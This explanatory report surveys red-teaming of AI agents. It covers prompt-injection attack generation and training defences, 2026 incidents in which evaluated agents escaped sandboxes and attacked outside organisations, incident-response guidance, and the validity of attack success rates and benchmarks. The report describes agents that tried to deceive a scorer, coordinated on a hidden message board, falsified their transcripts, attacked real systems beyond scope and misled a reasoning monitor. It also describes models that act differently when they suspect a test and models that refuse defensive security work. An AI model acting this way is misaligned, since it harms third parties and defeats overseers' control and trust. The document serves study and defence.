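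To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies, then scored how well the list explained attacks the red team had never produced, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a red team keeps finding new strategies, the score should rise as its collection of attacks grows.

RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or slowly fell after an early stage. Both kept adding attacks, but by this measure the added attacks contained little new.

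PIPETTE's remedy is to change the attack finder's reward. A successful attack earns a bonus if the current list of strategies explains it poorly, and almost no bonus if it repeats a known strategy. PIPETTE updates the list regularly, so the attack finder cannot keep earning the bonus for the same discovery. PIPETTE's score eventually reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, and agents trained on its attacks were the most robust in all four comparisons.

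Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama agent completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. To keep the agent useful, PIPETTE instead trains it to check whether outside material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual words of the agent's output, whereas ordinary reward training gives one score for the whole run. After this training, the Llama agent completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, and the Qwen3-4B agent's completion rate rose from 61.9% to 64.9%.

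He and colleagues also tested the complete method on two larger models. Under the stronger of the two adaptive searches, the method reduced the share of scenarios breached from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The Qwen agent completed 90% of user tasks under attack, instead of 97.5%.

These are large improvements, but the searches used a small attacking model with no instructions tailored to PIPETTE's defence. Attackers who knew the defence might do better, as they did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested. The process also ran only once, so it did not test for new weaknesses that the training might have created.

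The explanation is less certain than the result. PIPETTE's collections were the most varied, but they were also the largest and came from the most scenarios, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety. A model scored the strategies, and nobody has checked its scores against human judgement. He et al. therefore do not present repeated strategies as the only cause.

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of an exercise's value. Suppose one red team gets 200 false invoices past the invoice agent, all claiming that the supplier has changed banks. Another succeeds only three times, once each through an invoice, the supplier notes and a message from another agent. The first team has shown that one weakness is easy to exploit, which is useful, but the second has found three weaknesses for the firm to repair. A report should therefore group successes by the weakness they exploit,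 state which weaknesses the firm repaired, and show how the repaired agent performed against attacks that nobody had used in the repair.

### Human and automated testers

Srivastava and colleagues at Infosys reviewed research on automated red teaming. They describe human exercises as slow, expensive and hard to repeat often, and warn that testers can be inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack. Programs can run far more tests at lower cost and repeat them after each change to the system. But the reviewers favour combining the two, with people supervising the programs.

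In PIPETTE, two automated red teams produced thousands of attacks with little variety, which shows that scale alone is not enough. Human testers seem better at finding an approach that works at all, as they did in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues. But that was a competition with hundreds of participants, and a firm that hires two testers for a week should not expect the same results.

Ghosh and colleagues combined human-written and software-generated attacks in their case study. Human testers first wrote a strong attack for each scenario, which also confirmed that the goal was achievable and that the scoring worked. Lakera's software then produced variants of these attacks. This approach uses people where judgement matters most, but if every variant is based on the same human idea, the collection of attacks may be large but not varied.

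The attacks have to suit the application, whoever carries them out. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate means little if the test prompts have nothing to do with banking. They also suggest averaging the rate over several runs. Similarly, the "blocked" column in a purple-team record should give the number of attempts, such as "once in one attempt", not just "yes".

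### Few published results

Vendors of security products and testing services supply much of the available material on purple teaming for AI agents. They describe their methods more often than they publish measurements of a whole exercise. NVIDIA and Lakera went further than most by publicly releasing records of more than 10,000 runs. But NVIDIA was testing its own product, and Lakera owns the software that generated the attacks.

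Confidentiality is part of the reason. Reports from a bank test describe weaknesses in live systems, so the ECB requires strict control over who can read the reports, how long the firm keeps them and how it destroys them. Firms that test their own agents have similar reasons for secrecy. They could still publish summary figures, such as how many attack scenarios their defenders detected and how long the defenders took to stop them, without revealing how any attack worked.

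In the two main studies of agents described here, Ghosh and colleagues measured how far attacks got through a workflow, and He and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded before and after training. Neither study had a team of defenders on duty, so neither could measure how many attacks people would have noticed, stopped or explained. It is therefore unknown whether, or by how much, staged exercises improve a firm's response to attacks on its agents.

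## Keeping the test from harming outside systems

Security tests can harm people who have no part in them. The invoice firm's red team can safely send false invoices only while the agent pays from a mock account. If someone connects the test agent to the real bank by mistake, the next successful attack moves real money. In 2026, agents under security evaluation entered the real systems of several outside organisations.

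These evaluations measured how well agents can attack, not how well they resist attack. Developers run such tests before releasing a model, often as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice target and bring back a secret string (the "flag") as proof. They usually switch off the safeguards that stop a released model from helping with cyberattacks, because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. The agent then has the skill, the tools and an instruction to break in, so the test environment must keep it away from outside systems.

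### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Three days later, some of them began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what those agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

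OpenAI intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet, while giving it access to an internal repository of software packages. Both barriers failed. The repository did not separate its users' activity, so agents noticed one another and set up the message board mentioned earlier. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the agents also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the same service.

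Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible because the flaw they had to use could not produce a working attack. The agents looked for another way to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way.

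Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' efforts to deceive the scorer. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to beat, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. The agents also recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

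Hugging Face investigated the intrusion using language models, which sorted through more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI reports that it also detected anomalies internally. But OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

The investigators had unusually good access, with six days at OpenAI's premises, the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for their experiments. Even so, their findings have four main limits:

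- They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's response were all outside their remit.
- There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
- A small share of the relevant communication is missing from their data. They also could not say why so many runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down.
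- Some records were false. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of those examined contained falsified passages, all of them small.

Some of the tracing methods described earlier assume that the attacker cannot alter the log, but in this case the agents under investigation had altered part of it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were affected by their wish not to deter other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. One reader on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and argued that a neutral investigator should have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates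 transport accidents in the US.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had searched about 141,000 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth and changed Anthropic's explanation of the first three.

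All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. | It carried on despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. |
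| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. | It knew the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. | It stopped when it realised they were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise. |
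| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment. |

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, but Anthropic found the incidents only by reviewing old transcripts. The fourth incident dates from January 2026. The first search missed it because Anthropic had not realised that one set of runs also had internet access. Staff found that set in August 2026 while preparing transcripts for METR.

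Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is encouraging, but it does not show how often the search would miss an incident that looked different. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

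In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. Claude had said so repeatedly in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same tool results without the preceding conversation, they were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, then reran the model from that point. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

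When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, one that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's incorrect explanation that nothing real was at stake. The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as planned. But some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took a series of unauthorised actions. Tests like that need some other way to limit what the agent can do.

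### Testing the test environment

Siddik's review, written in July 2026 when only the first three Anthropic incidents were public, concludes that the evaluation environment belongs inside the security boundary and is not neutral equipment. Anyone who says a test is secure should therefore state six things. The table lists them with an example of each from the incidents. Some of the examples became public only after the review.

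| Part of the claim | What the evaluator should state | Example from the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems the agent may attack | Anthropic's prompts did not name them |
| Network access | Every connection out of the test, and whether someone has tried it | Anthropic's exercises had an open connection that the prompts denied |
| Privileges | The tools and credentials the agent can use | OpenAI's agents could post on the board with only the permissions needed to install software |
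| Records | What the evaluator saves of the agent's actions and network traffic | Anthropic still had the transcripts from January |
| Stop conditions | What ends a run, and who can end it | The early Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task |
| Responsibility for response | Who pauses the test, investigates and warns outsiders | An outside partner had built the exercises that Anthropic ran |

A test score contains none of this information. The best ExploitGym result in Siddik's review, 157 working attacks out of 898, indicates how capable the model was under the test conditions but not whether those conditions would have contained it. A statement that an agent "stayed in its sandbox" means little without a list of the agent's tools and connections.

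Siddik turns the six parts into a procedure. Before a run, the operators list and test every route out, record the permitted targets, limit credentials and tools to those targets, and make sure they can stop the agent. During the run, they keep network records and transcripts that would reveal a violation promptly. If they suspect a violation, they follow a plan that already assigns responsibility for pausing, notifying, containing and preserving evidence. The plan also divides these duties between the companies when one runs a test that another built.

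He marks every claim about the incidents as preliminary because the companies involved wrote both incident records, the records describe different failures, and the investigations were still under way. The records do not show how often such incidents happen, how likely an agent is to escape, whether one company's models are safer than another's, or whether any particular measure would have prevented the harm. For example, the first three Anthropic incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the chance that an agent will attack outsiders when it can, because the total includes every run that might have had internet access, even if it had none.

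Later disclosures justified this caution. Within two months, Anthropic had found another incident and withdrawn its explanation of the earlier ones, and METR's investigation had changed the understanding of what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. Siddik's main conclusion is unaffected because, whatever the agents wanted, they had a way out that their operators had not intended.

### Ten practices from three US agencies

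In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on preventing and handling such incidents. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), it is the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.

The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. They define an SI agent as a system that takes in information and acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, typically a generative model with software that gives it tools. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so an SI agent need not be superhuman. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to organisations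 that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, a group that includes the models in the July incidents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
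| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

**Prepare.** Several of the technical controls relate closely to what went wrong in July. The agencies advise organisations to limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, to use each piece of infrastructure only once. They also advise giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope, and routing any network access they need through a monitored gateway. Organisations should design their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". On that assumption, they can't count on an agent overlooking a wrongly configured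 network.

The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. But an AI red team can exceed its limits, so organisations should use one only where this could not harm critical systems. The second practice covers the people involved, and includes drills, criteria for rating how serious an incident is, partnerships with outside auditors and evaluators, and a channel for affected outsiders to report problems.

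**Detection** requires both watching the agents and checking the monitors, as the Mythos 5 case shows. Anthropic did not know that the model's reasoning could mislead one of its monitors until it tested that monitor on an incident it already knew about.

The **Respond** stage covers evidence and shutdown, which depend on the saved traces and stop mechanisms discussed earlier. Neither helps quickly if nobody is monitoring the test. In Anthropic's incidents, the evidence existed from the start, but nobody examined it until long after the runs had ended.

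The seventh practice, **recover**, requires fresh checks before restarting. New agents rebuilt OpenAI's message board after it was removed, which shows the danger of skipping these checks.

The last three practices involve reporting to the organisations harmed, the government and the public. Anthropic has notified all affected parties, published its analysis and released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it.

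The practices draw heavily on established security guidance, and the agencies expect the details to change as new technical solutions appear. Siddik's caution also applies to these practices. Many of the measures look sensible in light of the incidents, but nobody ran the same tests with and without the measures, so it is unknown how much harm each would have prevented.

### Instructed and uninstructed actions

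NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident counts whether or not it affects an outside party. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

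A footnote to the definition excludes most of the attacks that agent security tests use. If an agent acts on a prompt injection, the agencies consider the action instructed because an attacker directed it, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour.

For the invoice agent, the distinction could work like this:

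| Event | Did anyone instruct it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the account named in a planted line | Yes, the attacker | Not primarily a control incident, but still an ordinary security incident |
| The agent cannot match an invoice to a purchase order, so it alters the order and pays | No | Control incident |
| The agent tries to alter the order, but the database happens to be offline | No | Near-miss |

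The 2026 incidents are less clear-cut. The Anthropic case fits the definition because of the word "implicit". The models could be said to be following instructions, since Anthropic had told them to break into something and had not said what was off limits, but no reasonable reader of the task would think it authorised an attack on an unrelated company. At OpenAI, many agents were acting on requests from other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Each of those nine had instructions of a kind, but no operator or outside attacker had started the project, so it fits the definition if the agents are considered together.

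Testing resistance to attackers and testing for uninstructed behaviour require different set-ups. To test for uninstructed behaviour, the tester gives the agent a goal it cannot reach within the rules, leaves a way to reach it by breaking them, and records what the agent does. This test has no planted instruction and no attacker, so it has no attack success rate. An agent could pass either kind of test and fail the other. For example, it could resist every planted instruction in AgentDojo but still break the rules to reach its goal in the second test.

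Anthropic has built several tests of the second kind since the incidents. One recreates the Mythos 5 exercise, with a wrongly configured network and no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the figures mean for the real world. Before the incidents, it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope.

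Some defences, such as a cap on payments, limit the loss whether the agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice or breaks the rules on its own initiative. A detector that scans invoices for hidden instructions helps only in the first case, because the second involves no hidden instructions. The firm's investigator needs the record of what the agent read to tell the two cases apart afterwards.

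### The organisations on the receiving end

All this advice is for those who run the tests. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The objection is right that the guidance is written for those who train, evaluate and deploy agents, whom the agencies name as its audience, and not for the companies that those agents might break into. Most of the ten practices protect outsiders only indirectly, by making an escape less likely or shorter. All ten are voluntary, so a harmed company cannot use the guidance to insist that a developer follow them.

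But the agencies' recommended practices do cover affected parties. The eighth is to coordinate with them, and the second includes a reporting channel they can use to alert a developer who has not noticed the problem. The tenth, public reporting, could help companies that do not yet know they are affected.

These measures have two weaknesses. A developer can warn victims only after discovering the incident, which took about seven months in Anthropic's fourth case. A victim can use a developer's reporting channel only if it knows whose agent attacked it, which may not be clear from the intruder's actions. Hugging Face could not identify the language model behind the intrusion when it published its first account.

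Siddik recounts that Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack, because the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for analysis. The material looked like preparation for a crime. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data in-house. Siddik cites a benchmark of 2,390 tasks in which models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems more secure.

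A model cannot determine from attack code alone whether the person asking is the attacker or the victim. Siddik considers verified credentials for responders a promising solution, provided that an independent body issues them, they expire, and they can be revoked and audited. An attacker could still steal and misuse them. None of the agencies' ten headings covers how to distinguish victims from attackers, so a company in Hugging Face's position would still have to find its own way to analyse the evidence.

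## Whether the results measure what they claim

Suppose the invoice firm is choosing between two agents whose vendors report attack success rates of 2% and 8%. The agent with the lower rate isn't necessarily safer, because the vendors may have planted different instructions, allowed different numbers of attempts or defined success differently. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it.

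In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, work out when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. Their examples are jailbreaks of chat models, but they think the argument also applies to other kinds of red teaming that produce success rates.

### From a percentage to a claim about safety

They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Concluding from this difference that the new treatment is better means assuming that other patients would fare similarly, and that three-year survival is a good measure of "better" even though it ignores side effects and cost. If the researchers had followed one group for only two years, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

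The attacks in a test are a sample too. The tester wants to know a probability, *α*, that an attacker reaches a goal, and the attack success rate is only an estimate of it. To say which probability they mean, testers need a threat model with three parts:

- *s*, the success criterion, is the rule for what really counts as harmful behaviour. For the firm, it might be any payment to an account that the supplier does not own.
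- *D*, the distribution of goals, describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
- *C*, the conditions, covers what the attackers know, what they can access and how much effort they can spend.

Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal. Despite its name, an attack success rate often gives the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. For a goal drawn at random from *D*, two common versions are

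*α*₁ = P(a single attempt succeeds)

*α*ₙ = P(at least one of *n* attempts succeeds).

The actual test uses a list of goals in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can support a conclusion about relative safety if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two underlying probabilities would be meaningful even if the testers knew both exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately estimates its own probability. The two vendors' figures fail the first condition if one vendor allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 15, and they fail the second if one vendor's judge misses half the fraudulent payments.

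### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues find a failure of coherence in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that its method was more effective.

The established method got one response per harmful request. The new one got 8 responses under each of 49 model settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising. The first rate therefore estimates *α*₁ and the second, roughly, *α*₃₉₂. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates cannot establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison that gives the established method 392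 attempts too.

They then repeated the study's set-up on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The rate for the best of 49 responses rose when the settings made output more random, because more requests then had at least a small chance of success on each attempt.

In another experiment, they sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a smaller version of Llama 2, repeating each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain. Even so, testers who allow many attempts should also report how often a simple attack succeeds with the same number of attempts. Otherwise, readers may attribute success to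 the attack method when it came from repetition.

The list of goals can also be wrong. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies, and the study that introduced them reported over 80% success in the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The test counted answers to those last two as successful attacks, even though a model that gave them had done nothing wrong. The invoice firm would make this mistake if it planted a supplier's request to quote a reference number and counted the agent's compliance as a hijacking.

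### A judge that is right nine times in ten

If a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the rate it will report on average is

reported rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks but also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. If 5% of attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, and about two-thirds of the attacks counted as successes actually failed.

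| True rate | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The error is worst at the low scores that good agents get, and it grows with repeated attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, an agent that resists every attack has a 65% chance of appearing to fail at least once in ten attempts.

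Testers who know *t* and *f* can reverse the formula: (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the judge counts 8% of failures as successes, a reported 14% means a true rate of about 7.3%, and if it counts 12%, the true rate is about 2.6%. People have to check a large sample of the judge's decisions to estimate *f* precisely.

A judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers breach each of two systems half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge could catch 90% of successful attacks and wrongly count 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those rates could be 76% and 16%. The judge would then report success rates of 60% and 46%, a difference that comes entirely from its own errors.

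They also cite a published case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A judge that followed fixed rules scored one jailbreak at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%, respectively, so a buyer's choice of model would have depended on which judge was used.

Many agent tests avoid much of this by checking the mock bank's ledger, but tests of written output usually can't.

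### No successes in 300 trials

A larger test would not correct that judge's errors. With 300,000 trials instead of 300, the result would be a very precise 14%. More trials reduce only the error due to chance, which is often large for agents that rarely fail.

Suppose the firm runs 300 independent trials and the attacker never succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the firm can rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, after *n* trials with no successes, the highest rate the firm can't rule out is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This *p* is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

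| Independent trials without a success | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the firm tried 30 false invoices ten times each, it has 300 trials. But if each invoice either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the first row is the correct one. The calculation also assumes that the invoices are a fair sample of those the firm will receive, and nobody can guarantee that attackers will send similar ones.

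Comparing two low rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 2% to 1% at the same 95% confidence level, the firm would need about 2,300 trials of each version.

### Broken tasks and faulty scoring programs

Several groups have audited the benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten open-source agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, such as flaws in the tools they gave the agent. Seven had problems with outcome validity, meaning that the score might not reflect whether the agent had done the task, so at least four had both kinds of problem. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

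The faults in benchmarks are often mundane. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven of the recorded failures (4.7%) to the task rather than the agent. Some tasks sent the agent to search engines that no longer worked or to pages that required human verification, and one was impossible to complete. The audit also warns about scoring programs that reject valid solutions, and recommends publishing how often they do so.

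Other faults appear only when someone compares the instructions with the scoring program. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that the two can conflict even when each looks reasonable on its own. At the invoice firm, the task might be to pay this month's invoice, while the program accepts only a payment dated today. An agent that schedules the payment for the due date would fail.

An agent can also score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audits 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks with a detector for misleading scores. The researchers checked the detector on 53 science-benchmark traces that they had labelled by hand. In 38 of these, the agent had copied the answer from a source instead of working it out. The detector caught 29 of the 38 and wrongly flagged two of the 12 traces in which the agent had done the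 work.

That detector's precision was 94% on this sample, in which most agents had copied, but it would be lower where copying is rare. Benchmark auditors therefore need to report their own error rates too.

An agent can reach the correct final result through a bad process. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the right end state while breaking the required procedure. For example, an invoice agent that pays the right supplier without looking at the purchase order would pass the test, but could later pay a false invoice. Yun and colleagues found the same weakness in scoring when models guessed correctly which record an agent had cited.

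The problem extends beyond agents. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 conference papers on language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures the quality it is named after. The review warns that when tasks are only weakly linked to that quality, the results can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected policy, and it provides a checklist for benchmark designers. Such a checklist should catch flaws like the one in CSTM-Bench's composite score, which can rank a worse reader above a better one.

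Most of these audits looked at tests of ability, where a broken task makes the agent look worse than it is, but in a test of resistance to attack, a broken task usually makes the agent look better. Suppose the payment tool is broken in 20 of 100 scenarios and the attacker gets paid in eight. The reported attack success rate is 8%, but it is 10% among the 80 scenarios where an attack could have worked. Running each attacker goal by itself first, as AgentDojo does, would expose the 20 broken scenarios.

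### Models that suspect a test

A test with a mock bank predicts what an agent will do with a real one only if the agent behaves the same way with both. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because it doubted that Claude Haiku 4.5 was behaving as it would in real use, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests. The scenarios were all variants of three basic stories, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them as tests when it didn't say so.

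Suspicion of being tested has become more common since then. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it tried to leave its sandbox less often in controlled tests. Such results are harder to interpret given a figure from the model's system card. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

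An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, so these figures do not depend on what the model writes. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs of awareness connect to something the model did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a higher figure in December. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure is not comparable to the 43%, which comes from a different set of tests and counts only transcripts in which awareness affected a choice.

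Neither figure shows how the model would behave in real use. A model that suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs might suspect this almost as often when doing real work, in which case suspicion would not make its test behaviour unusual. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, its good results may depend on recognising tests. Testers can't tell which is the case without knowing how often the model has this suspicion in ordinary use and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of that change.

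Counting a model's written comments about being tested does not solve the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated as significant and not always put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. The count can also rise for reasons other than greater awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and changes in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

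A better method is to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The task offered a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

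| Model | Took the shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took the shortcut, told of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's shortcuts by about four-fifths. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison and calls the result very tentative. The line might also have reminded the model to behave well without changing what it believed about its situation. Either way, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with an obvious benchmark prompt would have measured a shortcut rate of 7%, even though the model took the shortcut in a third of the other runs.

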